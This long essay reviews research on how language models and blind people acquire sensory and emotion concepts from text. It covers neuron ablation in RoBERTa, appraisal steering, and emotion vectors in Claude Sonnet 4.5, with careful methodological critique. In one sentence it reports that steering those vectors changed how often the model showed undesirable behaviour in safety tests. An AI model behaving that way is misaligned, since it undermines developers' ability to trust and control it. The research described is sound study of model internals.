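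van Paridon and Lupyan, in *Implicit communication of word meaning through co-occurrence*, suggest that sighted people depend on the same process more than we tend to realise. Many words stand for things that are hard to observe, and people can still come to agree on their meanings by noticing how others use them. Blind people's knowledge of "blue" may then be less unusual than it seems, and rather like everyone's knowledge of "justice".

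### Do blind people rely more on words, or on touch?

If blind people use language to make up for missing sight, patterns of word use should predict their behaviour better than sighted people's. The results so far are mixed. Word vectors predicted blind people's sorting of animals by colour better than sighted people's, and they were slightly better at predicting blind people's responses to words for light. But word use in fiction predicted sighted people's colour associations better than blind people's. The blind participants in that study disagreed with one another more than the sighted participants did, which makes any group harder to predict.

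Anceresi and colleagues looked for a sign of this reliance that doesn't depend on people's opinions. They reanalysed an experiment in which 21 Italians who were born blind or lost their sight before the age of three, and 21 sighted Italians, heard real and invented adjectives and decided as quickly as possible which were real. People usually recognise a word faster if many other words are close to it in meaning. The researchers measured this closeness by averaging the cosine between the word's vector and those of its five nearest neighbours.

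Both groups were faster for words with closer neighbours, and the effect was stronger in blind people. In the fitted model, raising the average cosine by 0.1 makes blind people about 3.6% faster and sighted people about 2.5% faster. The difference between the groups is about 11 milliseconds for a one-second response, and it only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.047). Recognising "yellow" as a word is also very different from knowing which things are yellow. The result is consistent with blind people being more sensitive to how words are used, but it isn't strong evidence by itself.

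The evidence about touch is clearer. In *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025) asked 17 Dutch speakers blind from early in life and 17 sighted Dutch speakers how strongly people experience 100 things through each of six senses, including animals, musical instruments, foods, things with a distinctive feel and things with a distinctive smell. The researchers asked about people in general because they assumed blind participants would otherwise answer 0 to every question about sight.

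Xu and colleagues had reworded their questions to language models in much the same way, so this is close to the human comparison their study lacked. On a scale from 0 to 5, blind people rated sight 4.09 on average and sighted people rated it 4.36, a difference that was not statistically significant. Blind people evidently know that sight matters a lot to others. However, Speed and colleagues compared the groups' averages, so we can't tell from the result whether the groups agreed about each word. With 17 people in each group, the study could also have missed a small difference.

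For touch, blind people averaged 3.35 and sighted people 2.74, a significant difference. Although the question was about people in general, blind participants seem to have drawn on their own experience to answer it. A text-only model has no such experience, so its answers can only reflect how writers, most of whom are sighted, describe the importance of touch.

Animals were the only category in which blind people did not rate touch more highly, perhaps because people rarely handle animals such as alligators. In other studies, blind and sighted people also differ most on animals. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* found that blind people listed fewer perceptual features for animals than sighted people did and gestured less often for them, but gestured just as often for objects they can handle. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the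 absence of vision* found that the two groups differed more in judging how similar two birds or two mammals are than in judging how similar two places are, such as a swamp and a bay.

Blind people also learn about objects by touch, which affects which questions make a fair comparison with a text-only model. If a model and a blind person agree about the shape of a teapot, the person may have learned it by holding one, so the agreement is weak evidence about what people learn from language. Agreement about the stripes on a zebra or the colours of a sunset is much more informative, because the person can't have learned about those by touch.

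## Intervening inside a model: the case of emotion concepts

Researchers can switch off parts of a language model, but they can't switch off a blind person's sense of touch to find out what that person has learned from language alone. Li and colleagues used this method to study emotion concepts, and later teams found ways to alter such concepts inside a model as well as damage them.

### Do words name emotions or help form them?

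Suppose someone sees a colleague scowl and concludes that she is angry. *Neural Representations of Emotions in Visual, Auditory, and Modality‐Independent Regions* describes one explanation, a direct read-out, in which the observer recognises the emotion only from cues such as the face and voice. This fits the traditional view that words only report emotions.

Constructionists start from the premise that instances of the same emotion have little in common. A slammed door, a cold silence and a long email can all express anger. *The role of language in emotion* argues that the word "anger" acts as a kind of glue for such different cases. A child who hears adults use one word for all three has a reason to look for what they share.

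The same paper treats emotion concepts as embodied too, much as Barsalou proposed, and constructionists don't claim that these concepts consist only of words. Brain research gives embodiment some support. *More than labels* reports that activity in the primary somatosensory areas, which process touch and other bodily sensations, differs between emotion words. It also notes that young children begin to sort faces into specific emotions, rather than just pleasant and unpleasant ones, at about the time their language develops. In *Conceptual knowledge increasingly supports emotion understanding as perceptual contribution declines with age*, the psychologist Wanze Xie studied children aged 5 to 10 and found that conceptual knowledge contributes more to their understanding of emotions as they get older, while perception contributes less.

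But children gain words and experience together, so Li and colleagues turned to a language model. They reasoned that if language helps form emotion categories, it should be a sufficient way to learn them, though not the only way.

### Twenty-seven yes-or-no questions

The researchers used GoEmotions, a collection of 58,009 English Reddit comments that 82 people had labelled with 27 emotions. They turned it into 27 separate tasks, such as deciding whether a comment expresses remorse. They used 80% of the comments for training and 10% for testing, and counted an emotion only if most of a comment's raters agreed on it.

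RoBERTa fills in blanks and doesn't follow instructions, so the researchers trained a prompt to do the job of a question. They placed 100 extra vectors in front of each comment, along with a blank for "yes" or "no". A program then adjusted the numbers in these vectors to make the correct answer more probable. The resulting prompt contains no readable words. Each prompt has 100 × 768 = 76,800 adjustable numbers. RoBERTa's own weights, about 125 million of them, did not change.

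The researchers trained each prompt 12 times from different random starting points, which gave 324 trained prompts in all. Average accuracy on the test comments ranged from 68.04% for realization to 96.43% for gratitude. The table shows seven of the emotions. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between raters, and is 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree.

| Emotion | Agreement between raters | RoBERTa's average accuracy | Standard deviation over 12 prompts |
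|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | 0.75 | 96.4% | 0.4 points |
| Love | 0.56 | 95.5% | 1.6 points |
| Remorse | 0.36 | 89.2% | 13.5 points |
| Fear | 0.39 | 85.0% | 13.5 points |
| Grief | 0.10 | 81.7% | 14.0 points |
| Relief | 0.19 | 68.5% | 8.7 points |
| Realization | 0.16 | 68.0% | 5.7 points |

RoBERTa did better on emotions that the raters agreed about, with a correlation of 0.80 across all 27 emotions. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that it had learned an understanding that people share. Noisy labels would produce the same pattern, because even a perfect reader would often disagree with labels that the raters disagreed about. Scores also varied between prompts. The standard deviation for grief was 14 points, so one grief prompt could easily score 70% and another 95% with the same network.

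### Which neurons track pleasantness?

The researchers next looked for neurons that respond to particular attributes of emotions. They gave RoBERTa each trained prompt without any comment text and recorded the activation of 36,864 neurons (3,072 in each of its 12 layers). They then averaged each neuron's activations over the 12 versions of each prompt, which left 27 numbers per neuron, one for each emotion.

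They also needed human ratings of the same 27 emotions, and collected 14 attributes from three groups of people:

- Thirty people rated valence and arousal.
- Another 30 rated how well each emotion fits six stereotyped facial expressions: happiness, anger, sadness, fear, surprise and disgust.
- A further 299 each recalled an event that had made them feel one of the emotions and answered 38 questions about it. The researchers condensed the answers into six appraisals, or judgements about a situation, such as how fair it was, how much control the person had and whether it concerned themselves.

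The researchers then ran a representational similarity analysis on each neuron separately. For each of the 351 possible pairs of the 27 emotions, they compared the difference in the neuron's activation with the difference in people's ratings of an attribute. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.8 for joy, 0.7 for love and 0.1 for grief. People rate joy and love as about equally pleasant and grief as far less so, so this neuron is a good match for valence. A neuron with the reverse pattern would match equally well.

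With 14 attributes, this required 516,096 comparisons. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Li and colleagues still found neurons that matched each attribute, and these neurons were spread over all the layers. Different attributes tended to have different best-matching neurons, but the lists had to overlap once they were long enough. For example, 14 lists of 4,000 neurons have 56,000 entries in total, and RoBERTa has only 36,864 neurons.

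### Switching the neurons off

For each attribute, the researchers set the activations of the best-matching neurons to zero while RoBERTa answered the 27 questions about the test comments. They tried seven set sizes, from 1,500 to 6,000 neurons (4% to 16% of the total). Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons harmed performance less, and the difference was clearest with 4,000 neurons.

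For 12 of the 14 attributes, the extra damage was statistically significant for at least some of the neuron counts tested. The exceptions were similarity to the disgusted face and how much a situation concerned the person themselves.

Li and colleagues found the case of disgust puzzling because RoBERTa has neurons that match the attribute, and people's concepts reflect it too. They suggest that knowledge of some attributes may need to be combined with other experience before it becomes useful, but say their study can't settle this. A simpler possibility is that recognising disgust in a Reddit comment doesn't require information about wrinkled noses.

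The researchers also tested whether RoBERTa relied on a given attribute much more for some emotions than for others. None of their 98 tests found distinct clusters among the 27 emotions, so they suggested that a single mechanism serves all emotions. This evidence is weak because the tests detect separate clusters, not gradual differences, and each used only 27 data points.

### What does 68% mean?

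Accuracy on a yes-or-no question means little unless we know how often the correct answer is yes. If every comment expressed exactly one of the 27 emotions and the emotions were equally common, each would apply to 3.7% of comments. A program that always answered "no" would then score 96.3%, about the same as RoBERTa's best result and far above its 68% for realization.

Li and colleagues don't report the share of "yes" answers, but they probably used a balanced set. If most answers had been "no", always answering "no" would have scored much higher than their prompt did, which is unlikely for a prompt trained to give correct answers. According to a note in the published code, thunlp's *Model Emotion* (2023), the training data differ slightly from one random start to the next, which would make sense if the program drew a new sample of "no" comments each time. If the test set was balanced in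 the same way, guessing would score 50%, so RoBERTa's 68% for realization is about a third of the way from guessing to a perfect score.

In a test where half the correct answers are "yes" and half are "no", a model that can no longer recognise remorse scores 50%, and so does one that still recognises it but now answers "no" to everything. Separate scores for "yes" and "no" comments would distinguish the two. Without them, we can't rule out that some of the damage came from a shift towards one answer.

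### How much came from pre-training?

RoBERTa's weights stayed fixed, but the prompts could still pick up information from the human labels. For example, a prompt for gratitude might direct the network's attention to the word "thanks", which would have been a reliable sign of gratitude in the training comments.

A more serious problem is that the labels may also have influenced the search for neurons. A comment can have several labels, so the same comment may be labelled as both anger and annoyance. The prompts for these two emotions were therefore trained partly on the same comments, and may have become similar for that reason alone. Neurons would respond to them similarly, and since people rate anger and annoyance as similarly unpleasant, some neurons would appear to track valence. The similarity would come at least partly from GoEmotions, rather than from what RoBERTa learned in pre-training.

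To test how much this matters, researchers could train the same 27 prompts on a copy of RoBERTa with random weights and repeat every step. I expect this copy would do poorly on most emotions, though perhaps a little better than guessing where one word gives the answer away. It would still yield 4,000 "best-matching" neurons for valence, because some neurons always rank highest, however weakly they match. If switching off the best-matching neurons did more harm than switching off random ones in the pre-trained RoBERTa but not in the copy, the difference must come from pre-training. Li and colleagues didn't run this comparison.

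Still, most of the accuracy probably comes from pre-training. The prompts contain few numbers compared with the network, and RoBERTa had to judge comments that neither it nor the prompts had been trained on. Recognising remorse in "I should have called her back while I had the chance" requires understanding how the words fit together, which a prompt that is the same for every comment can't supply. But the experiment doesn't measure how much of the accuracy comes from pre-training, and a simple word-counting program trained on the same labels might have scored surprisingly well.

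### Are random neurons a fair comparison?

Switching off the same number of random neurons controls for how many neurons are lost, but not for how much they respond to the prompts. A neuron can match an attribute only if its activation differs between the 27 prompts. Many random neurons may hardly respond to the prompts, so switching them off would do little harm. Some of the extra damage from switching off the matched neurons could therefore arise because they respond more, not because they carry information about emotion.

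A stricter comparison would use neurons from the same layers that vary as much between prompts but match none of the 14 attributes. It would also help to test the damaged network on an unrelated task, such as deciding whether a comment mentions food. If it did equally badly on that task, the neurons might be used for answering yes-or-no questions in general.

A random set of 4,000 neurons contains, on average, 4,000² / 36,864 ≈ 434 of the 4,000 that best match any given attribute. Li and colleagues' random control therefore does some of the same damage as the real test, so the difference between them understates the effect of targeting the best-matching neurons.

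The number of random sets they used is less clear. They report 34,020 runs, but 14 attributes × 27 emotions × 12 prompts × 7 sizes makes only 31,752. Adding a fifteenth condition gives exactly 34,020, which would fit a design where all 14 attributes shared a single random set for each prompt and size. If so, an unusually harmless random set would have made every attribute look important, though averaging over 12 prompts reduces that risk.

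Setting a neuron to zero also removes more than information. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.1 for pleasant comments and 1.9 for unpleasant ones, and the next layer multiplies it by 0.5, so it contributes 1.05 or 0.95. Zeroing it removes the difference of 0.1, which is the information about pleasantness, but also removes a steady contribution of about 1 that the rest of the network depends on. Replacing the activation with its average, 2.0, would remove only the difference. The published code can also use random numbers between 0 and 1 in place of zeros, but the paper reports results only for zeros.

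The experiment gives good evidence that RoBERTa's answers depend more on the attribute-matching neurons than on typical ones. Because of these problems, it gives weaker evidence that the answers depend on knowledge of fairness or pleasantness in particular.

### The link to human judgements

Li and colleagues also tested whether the attributes that matter for RoBERTa's performance matter to people. They asked 61 people to rate the similarity of each pair of emotions from 1 to 9, without telling them what to base the ratings on. They then measured how well each attribute explained the ratings and used this as its weight in people's concepts. Twelve attributes had significant weight, the same number as for RoBERTa, but the two sets differed. Arousal and how far a situation concerned other people mattered for RoBERTa's performance but had no significant weight in people's similarity ratings.

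For each of the 27 emotions, the researchers then correlated the 14 weights with the damage from switching off the corresponding neurons. The average correlation peaked at 0.473, with 4,000 neurons. They report an extremely small *p* value, but they calculated it by treating the 27 emotions as independent samples, when all of them used the same 14 human weights and the same lists of neurons. A single correlation across 14 attributes would need to reach about 0.53 to be significant by the usual two-sided standard.

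Noise in the ratings could also produce a correlation. If people's ratings of an attribute are unreliable, they will explain little about how similar emotions seem. Using them to select neurons will also yield the wrong ones, so switching those neurons off will do little harm. Both numbers would be low for that attribute, which would raise the correlation without any deeper resemblance between RoBERTa and people.

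Even a perfect correlation would not show how people recognise emotions. The 61 participants compared words on a screen, a task that depends heavily on language, whereas someone who notices that a friend is grieving may rely on the friend's voice on the phone or a memory of an earlier loss. Switching off RoBERTa's neurons shows that the model uses certain information when it processes a comment. To show that people use the same information, researchers would have to interfere with it in people.

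### Changing an appraisal to change an emotion

Damaging a network by removing parts of it is an imprecise test, because a model can get worse at a task for many reasons. Steering is a more specific test, in which the researcher adds a vector to the network's activations and checks whether the output changes as a theory predicts.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025) tests predictions from appraisal theory, which holds that emotions arise from how people evaluate a situation. For example, someone feels guilt about a bad event they think they caused, but anger if they think another person caused it. A model that uses appraisals to infer emotions should therefore switch its answer from guilt to anger when researchers raise its estimate of someone else's responsibility.

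Tak and colleagues used 6,800 short descriptions of events, such as baking a strawberry cobbler or facing a housemate with a knife. The people who wrote them had also reported their own emotion and rated the event on appraisals such as pleasantness. One advantage of these labels over those for Reddit comments is that they come from the person who had the emotion. But the reported emotion is hard to guess. Other people choose it from 13 options only about half the time, and the ten models tested chose it about 40% of the time or more. The researchers analysed only the examples that a model got right.

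The researchers first located where the models determine an emotion. They ran a model on one description, copied some of its activations and pasted them into the same places while the model processed a different description. If the answer for the second description changed to the emotion of the first, the copied activations must have carried that emotion. In all ten models, this worked best in the middle layers. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, the critical ones were the ninth to eleventh.

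Two further checks by Tak and colleagues addressed weaknesses like those in Li and colleagues' experiment. They knocked out activations by setting them to zero and, separately, by replacing them with random values of the same overall size, and the same layers mattered with both methods. They also gave Llama 3.2 1B a task with similar wording but no emotional content, naming the first word of the description, and found that the final layers mattered most for it.

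To steer the model, they trained a simple formula to predict each appraisal rating from the activations **x** in a layer:

predicted rating = **v** · **x** + *b*

The vector **v** points in the direction in which, say, pleasantness increases, and *b* is a constant. Appraisals overlap, so the researchers removed the part of **v** that the other appraisals' vectors could account for. They called what was left **z**, and added it to the activations:

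new **x** = **x** + *β* **z** / |**z**|

Here *β* sets the strength and direction of the change. Suppose the vector for pleasantness is (3, 4) and the only other appraisal has the vector (1, 0). Removing the overlap leaves (0, 4), which becomes (0, 1) when scaled to a length of 1. With *β* = 2, activations of (1, 1) change to (1, 3).

At the ninth layer of Llama 3.2 1B, the results largely followed the theory. Raising pleasantness produced more answers of joy and pride, and lowering it produced more sadness, guilt and anger. Raising other people's responsibility produced more anger, and lowering it produced more guilt. The paper gives inconsistent results for raising pleasantness and other people's responsibility together, reporting more pride and no joy in one place and more joy in another. Changing earlier layers gave results that made no psychological sense, and changing the last layers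 had no effect.

A swing from guilt to anger is much harder to explain by general damage than a fall in accuracy is. But steering can push a network into states it never reaches by itself, so it shows that a direction can control the answer but leaves some doubt about whether the model normally gets to its answer that way. Tak and colleagues acknowledge that appraisals may simply accompany emotions inside the model, or that the emotion may come first. They also did the steering mainly on one small model. All ten models had been through post-training, so the study can't show that pre-training alone produced these directions.

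### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In April 2026, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic applied related methods to one of the company's commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They started with 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "brooding" and "desperate", and asked the model to write 12 stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion, or 205,200 stories in total. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the feeling through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue and circumstances.

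The researchers recorded the model's activations as it processed each story and averaged them over all the stories for each emotion. They then subtracted the average over all emotions, which left a vector for what was distinctive about each one. They also removed patterns common in neutral conversations.

The main dimension along which the vectors differed ran from unpleasant to pleasant emotions (valence), and another ran from calm to intense ones (arousal). For the 45 emotions that an earlier study of people had also covered, the vectors' positions correlated with human ratings at 0.81 for valence and 0.66 for arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues weren't surprised by this, and expected simple word vectors to show much the same pattern.

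Other tests were harder to pass just by recognising emotional words. The researchers gave the model a message from someone who felt great after taking the painkiller Tylenol, and varied only the dose. At a dangerous dose, activity along the "terrified" vector rose in the later layers, although the message was cheerful. Early layers responded to an emotion word even in a phrase like "not feeling happy", but the response had almost disappeared by the later layers.

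Steering with the vectors changed the tone of the model's writing and which activities it said it preferred. It also made undesirable behaviour in safety tests more or less likely, depending on the emotion. The researchers call these effects "functional emotions", and stress that they don't imply that the model feels anything. The vectors mostly reflected whichever emotion was relevant to the next few words, whether it belonged to the user, the assistant or a character in a story, rather than a lasting mood.

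### A ban on words leaves their neighbours

The ban on emotion words was supposed to show that the vectors represent concepts and not just vocabulary. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tested this reasoning with a much simpler learner. It followed the same procedure but used new stories, because Anthropic had not released the originals, and replaced the language model's activations with the average of fixed word vectors.

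This was enough to identify a story's emotion well, including in stories on new topics. One of Anthropic's examples for "desperate" describes a man facing arrest who has lost his job and been left by his wife. The word does not appear in the story, but many words that often occur near it do. Vectors built from stories were 6 to 28 percentage points more accurate than vectors for the emotion words alone, but the emotion words still reproduced most of the result.

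This result is encouraging for the question of what text can teach, because it means that even simple statistics of word use contain a good deal of information about which situations go with which emotions. It also means that detecting an emotion in a model's activations isn't good evidence of an abstract concept unless a simpler method fails at the same task. The replication doesn't explain the effects of steering, and averaging fixed word vectors would probably not reveal that a cheerful message describes an overdose.

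### Why an assistant is weaker evidence about text

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is limited as evidence about text alone because, like other leading commercial models, it has been post-trained, it can process images, and its training data is private. It also wrote the stories from which the researchers derived the vectors, so any ideas about emotion it picked up in post-training could have shaped the vectors.

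Sofroniew and colleagues argue that the model mostly inherited its emotion representations from pre-training. They compared the base model with the post-trained one, measuring activity along the same vectors just before the assistant's reply. The activations in the two models correlated at 0.83 for neutral prompts and 0.67 for emotionally difficult ones. Post-training increased the activation of gloomy and reflective emotions and reduced that of playful or spiteful ones.

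This makes their argument plausible, but it isn't an independent test of the base model. The researchers assumed that each vector kept its meaning through post-training, rather than deriving new vectors from the base model. A stronger test would calculate vectors from the base model's activations on human-written stories, then check whether the new vectors had the same arrangement and effects. The images in the base model's training data would still be a problem.

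Models with public training records offer a better way to find out when emotion concepts appear. *Too Categorical to be Human* compared the emotion concepts of 72 people with those of eight models, then followed a ninth model, Olmo 3 7B, through several stages of training. The people and models rated how they would appraise 270 imagined situations, covering 15 emotions, on 17 scales. Each question named the emotion.

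The models arranged the emotions broadly as people did, but each model rated situations involving the same emotion more alike than people did and placed different emotions further apart. Some of this difference may come from noise in the human ratings, because the researchers had fewer than four people's ratings for each situation, and those people often disagreed. But the disagreements weren't random, since individuals kept their own rating habits across situations.

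In Olmo 3, the neat categories were already present after mid-training, a stage between the main pre-training and post-training, and post-training didn't change them much. So at least this difference from people doesn't come from turning the model into an assistant. However, mid-training data is specially selected, so it is an imperfect stand-in for ordinary text.

The study measured ratings and didn't intervene on the model. Earlier versions of Olmo are also public, so researchers could repeat Tak and colleagues' steering at each stage of training, starting from random weights. If raising someone else's responsibility turned guilt into anger before any post-training, that would be much better evidence that a model can learn from text to use appraisals.

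## From the model to the human mind

If researchers repeat the steering experiment on a base model and find that it uses responsibility to tell anger from guilt, they will have shown that a learner can learn to do this from text. They still won't know whether a child learns about guilt from what people say, from having felt guilty, or from both.

### How something could happen, and how it does

Philosophers of science distinguish how-possibly explanations, which describe one way a result could come about, from how-actually explanations, which identify the process that actually produces it. Suzuki and Sugawara (2026) apply this distinction to language models in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*.

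One of their examples is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Schelling placed two kinds of token on a grid and moved any token that had too few neighbours of its own kind, for example fewer than a third. The tokens ended up in separate blocks, although the rule never required most of a token's neighbours to be of its own kind. Many people had believed that segregation in cities must come from strong prejudice or systematic discrimination, and the model gave them a reason to doubt that either was necessary. The model doesn't show why a particular city is segregated, which would take evidence from that city, such as records of who was refused a mortgage.

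Schelling's grid model showed that mild preferences about neighbors can produce segregation, but it isn't evidence of what caused segregation in Chicago. A text-only model is useful in the same way. GPT-3.5's ratings of how unpleasant grief is give reason to doubt that only a creature with feelings could know this, but they aren't evidence of how people learned it.

The philosophy paper *How to Explain How-Possibly* also distinguishes showing that something is possible from explaining how it is possible. A commercial model that nobody can look inside can only show that something is possible. The experiment that deleted sentences from novels and retrained the word vectors partly explained how, because it traced a link from "white" to "cold" through words for things like snow.

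Two learners can also behave alike for different reasons. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, discuss an example from one of their critics, Philip Resnik: sharks find prey by sensing electric fields, and dolphins by listening for echoes. Resnik also imagines aliens who learn to produce language by reading everything ever written, and asks why anyone would expect their brains to work like ours.

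Futrell and Mahowald answer that dolphin scientists would learn a lot if some sharks with easily examined brains turned up. The scientists would have to ask what catching prey requires, and whether dolphins' and sharks' methods have anything in common at a more abstract level. This is a good reason to study the sharks, but the scientists would still have to test any resulting ideas on dolphins.

Accurate predictions don't settle the matter either. Ladyman and Nefdt, in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, point out that Tycho Brahe's model of the heavens, in which the sun circles the Earth, fitted the observations as well as Copernicus's did. They conclude that a model can be scientifically good without revealing causes. Some critics go further and compare language models to epicycles, the circles upon circles that Ptolemy used to predict the motions of the planets, as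 Futrell and Mahowald (2026) describe in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*. Enough epicycles can reproduce any path, so a good fit is little evidence of how planets really move. The critics argue that if a large network can approximate almost anything, its match with people is equally uninformative.

This objection is strongest when researchers have fitted the model to human answers, as Wu and colleagues did with their ratings of the senses and movement. It is weaker for a result like GPT-3's sensitivity to octaves, because nobody trained the model on those similarity judgements.

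To count as a how-actually explanation, a model would have to meet two requirements that Suzuki and Sugawara take from Cao and Yamins. First, it must receive the same kind of input as people, do the relevant task and predict people's behaviour broadly, including their mistakes. Second, its internal stages must correspond to stages in the brain, by the same sort of mapping that researchers use to match one person's brain to another's.

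Some networks that recognise objects in photographs resemble the human visual system fairly closely. Their early layers best predict activity in the first visual area of the brain, and their later layers best predict activity further along the same pathway. Language models resemble human language processing much less closely. Predictions based on them underestimate how long people take to read sentences such as "The horse raced past the barn fell", which readers first misinterpret and then have to reread. Language models do predict some of the brain's activity during reading, but untrained networks do too, to a lesser degree. In an independent reanalysis of one well-known set of brain scans, simple variables such as sentence length and word position explained much of the models' success.

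Suzuki and Sugawara treat the two kinds of explanation as ends of a scale and place models trained on a child-sized amount of text, such as those in the BabyLM Challenge, between them. For sensory concepts, however, no reduction in training text is enough. Sighted people's input includes the sight of strawberries, so a text-only model cannot satisfy the first requirement as an account of how they learn about red. It could explain at most the part of their knowledge that comes through words.

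### Three conditions for a model of human learning

Cognitive psychologists have proposed three more practical conditions for using a language model to explain how people learn what words mean:

1. The model learns by a transparent mechanism that people could plausibly use.
2. It learns from no more text than a person could encounter in a lifetime.
3. Researchers do not assume that text provides all of a word's meaning.

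The simplest programs do best on the first condition. A program that strengthens the link between two words whenever they occur together is easy to inspect, and people probably learn some associations in a similar way. Programs that learn by correcting their predictions are more controversial. Some researchers find this plausible because people also learn from mistakes. Others object that such networks tend to lose more old knowledge than people do when they learn something new. Large models are also so complex that researchers often can't say why a model gave a particular answer.

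For the second condition, estimates of an adult's total exposure to language run from about 200 million words, for a 20-year-old who rarely reads, to 2 billion, for a keen reader over 60. The table applies the first two conditions to some of the learners in earlier studies.

| Learner | Plausible, transparent mechanism? | A lifetime's text or less? |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of animals and colours in film subtitles | Yes | Yes |
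| Latent semantic analysis | Arguably | Yes |
| BabyLM models | Disputed | Yes, but read many times |
| RoBERTa | Disputed, and hard to inspect | No |
| GPT-4 | No, partly because of human feedback | No |

According to Suzuki and Sugawara, many of the best early BabyLM entries went through their text hundreds or thousands of times, which is more often than people reread books.

The conditions can also conflict. The most plausible mechanism in the table, counting which words occur together, leads to mistakes like the pink panther, which blind people don't make. GPT-4, whose mechanism is the least plausible, avoids them. A researcher who insists on the first condition may therefore get a learner that behaves less like a person.

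The third condition concerns what researchers claim. A study would fail it by concluding from a model's good score that people need only language to do the same task. Li and colleagues meet it because they drew no conclusion about where emotional feelings come from. Studies that combine word statistics with people's ratings of perception also meet it.

A defender of the text-only method can reply that an existence proof doesn't need to meet any of these conditions. This is correct for the first two of the four claims about the strawberry, but the psychologists' conditions matter for the other two because those claims are about people.

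### What a good match leaves out

Even a model that met all three conditions might match people on one test by luck. Shah and Varma's three steps are to adapt a task, choose a linking hypothesis, and measure the fit. They argue that if the assumptions at each step are reasonable and the model's pattern of results matches people's, researchers may use the model to predict how people will respond to new items. Success on many tasks also gives researchers some confidence that the model will match people on the next one.

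Shah and Varma rank prediction above explanation. This makes sense for a publisher who wants to know which sentences will slow readers down. It helps much less in working out where people's knowledge of colour comes from, since a model could predict every answer people give and still have learned those answers in a different way from people.

They divide the likely mistakes into two groups. Pitfalls of commission are faults in the comparison itself, such as linking hypotheses that connect very different quantities and models too opaque to examine. Looking inside a model only partly addresses this opacity. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) notes that a researcher may train a small program to detect a feature in a model's activations and find nothing, even though the feature is there in another form.

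Undisclosed post-training belongs in this group too. In *Large language models have learned to use language*, Lupyan (2025) notes that base models assign higher probabilities to grammatical sentences but, when asked, seem unable to say whether a sentence is grammatical. In preliminary tests, they could produce an implausible sentence, such as one about a barking cat, but had trouble producing a meaningless one on purpose. The ability to judge grammar seems to appear after a little post-training, even when the examples include no judgements of grammar. Lupyan adds that five-year-olds use language very well without being able to explain what is wrong with a bad sentence. So a base model's failure to answer a direct question about lemons may reflect how well it can answer questions as much as what it has learned from text.

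Averages cause a further problem. A model learns from the writing of millions of people, and researchers usually compare it with the mean of many people's ratings. If ten people rate how strongly they experience a library by smell, five might think of old paper and answer 4, while the other five answer 0. A model that answers 2 then matches the mean exactly, even though none of the ten people gave that answer.

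This matters for studies of blindness, where individual differences are often the most interesting result. In Marmor's research and a later study, some blind people's colour judgements formed a wheel and others' did not. A group average would describe neither group well. It would also obscure the question psychologists most want to answer, which is what the first group had read, heard or been taught that the second had not.

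Pitfalls of omission come from studying one ability in isolation. Psychologists who measure individual differences look at which abilities go together, for example whether people who are good at verbal tests are also good at spatial ones. Shah and Varma say that research on language models has paid almost no attention to this. The same approach could be used to study concepts. If people learn about the colours of animals and the smells of flowers mainly from language, those who know a lot about one should tend to know a lot about the other, provided they have no direct experience of either.

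Most studies also leave out development, because they test only the finished model. Some developers of open models publish copies saved during training, which a researcher could use to check whether a model and blind children learn facts about colour in a similar order. If children learned early that people can't feel colours with their hands, and a model learned this long after learning the colours of a hundred animals, the two would probably be learning in different ways. But the model's order may reflect only the order of its training text, so the researcher would need to retrain it with the text rearranged.

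### Which people, and which language?

Most of the evidence so far comes from English. Futrell and Mahowald note that language models work best in English and the other languages with enormous amounts of text online, and Shah and Varma warn that models trained mostly on Western writing may not represent other cultures well. The human samples are also limited, since many participants were students or paid online volunteers, and the studies of blind people often had about 20 people in each group.

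Kwon, Houlihan and Phillips (2025), in *Cross-Cultural Emotion Concept Representation*, tested how much people's concepts of emotion depend on the language they speak. They asked 839 English speakers and 369 Korean speakers to rate the similarity of pairs drawn from 57 emotions, from 0 to 100. The two groups' average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.72. In both languages, pleasant emotions formed one cluster and unpleasant emotions another.

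English speakers placed unhappiness close to despair and hopelessness, while Korean speakers placed it close to anger and exasperation. English speakers also rated guilt and shame as more alike than Korean speakers did. Squaring the correlation of 0.72 gives 0.52, so the researchers describe 48% of the variation as unshared. Some of that 48% must be noise, since only about 15 people on average rated each of the 1,596 pairs. The researchers also chose the emotions in English and then translated them, which leaves out any emotion that only Korean has a word for.

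They then gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 the same task in both languages. These are the correlations with each group of people:

| Model and language of the question | English speakers | Korean speakers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, in English | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, in Korean | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Claude 3.5, in English | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Claude 3.5, in Korean | 0.88 | 0.77 |

Asking in Korean moved both models slightly towards Korean speakers, but they remained closer to English speakers. The models organise emotions much as English speakers do, but a researcher who tested only Americans would have concluded that they organise them almost exactly as people in general do.

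By contrast, when Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT-4 about colours in Russian, it separated light blue from dark blue, as Russian speakers do. This distinction may be easier for a model to learn from text than how close guilt is to shame, because Russian writers have to choose between *goluboy* and *siniy* every time they mention something blue. The closeness of guilt and shame has to be inferred from many contexts, and a model trained on far more English than Korean text may infer it mostly from English.

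Neither result shows what Korean text alone can teach. Both assistants had been trained on Korean and English text and had been through post-training, so the English pattern may have come from English web pages or from English-speaking raters. A model trained only on Korean would separate these possibilities. Futrell and Mahowald would add that the reliance on English is a limit of current research that could be overcome. They are right about languages with a large written literature, but probably not about a language like Jahai.

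### Does language do more in thought than psychologists assumed?

Most of these cautions concern how much a model can reveal about people. Lupyan and colleagues make the bolder argument that language may do more for people than add facts, such as the chemical formula of water, to concepts they already have. Psychologists have traditionally given language only that smaller role, and have explained basic concepts through perception and action or through innate knowledge. The new argument draws on the success of networks that have no special machinery for language but learned to summarise documents, draw analogies and help diagnose patients after training mainly on text.

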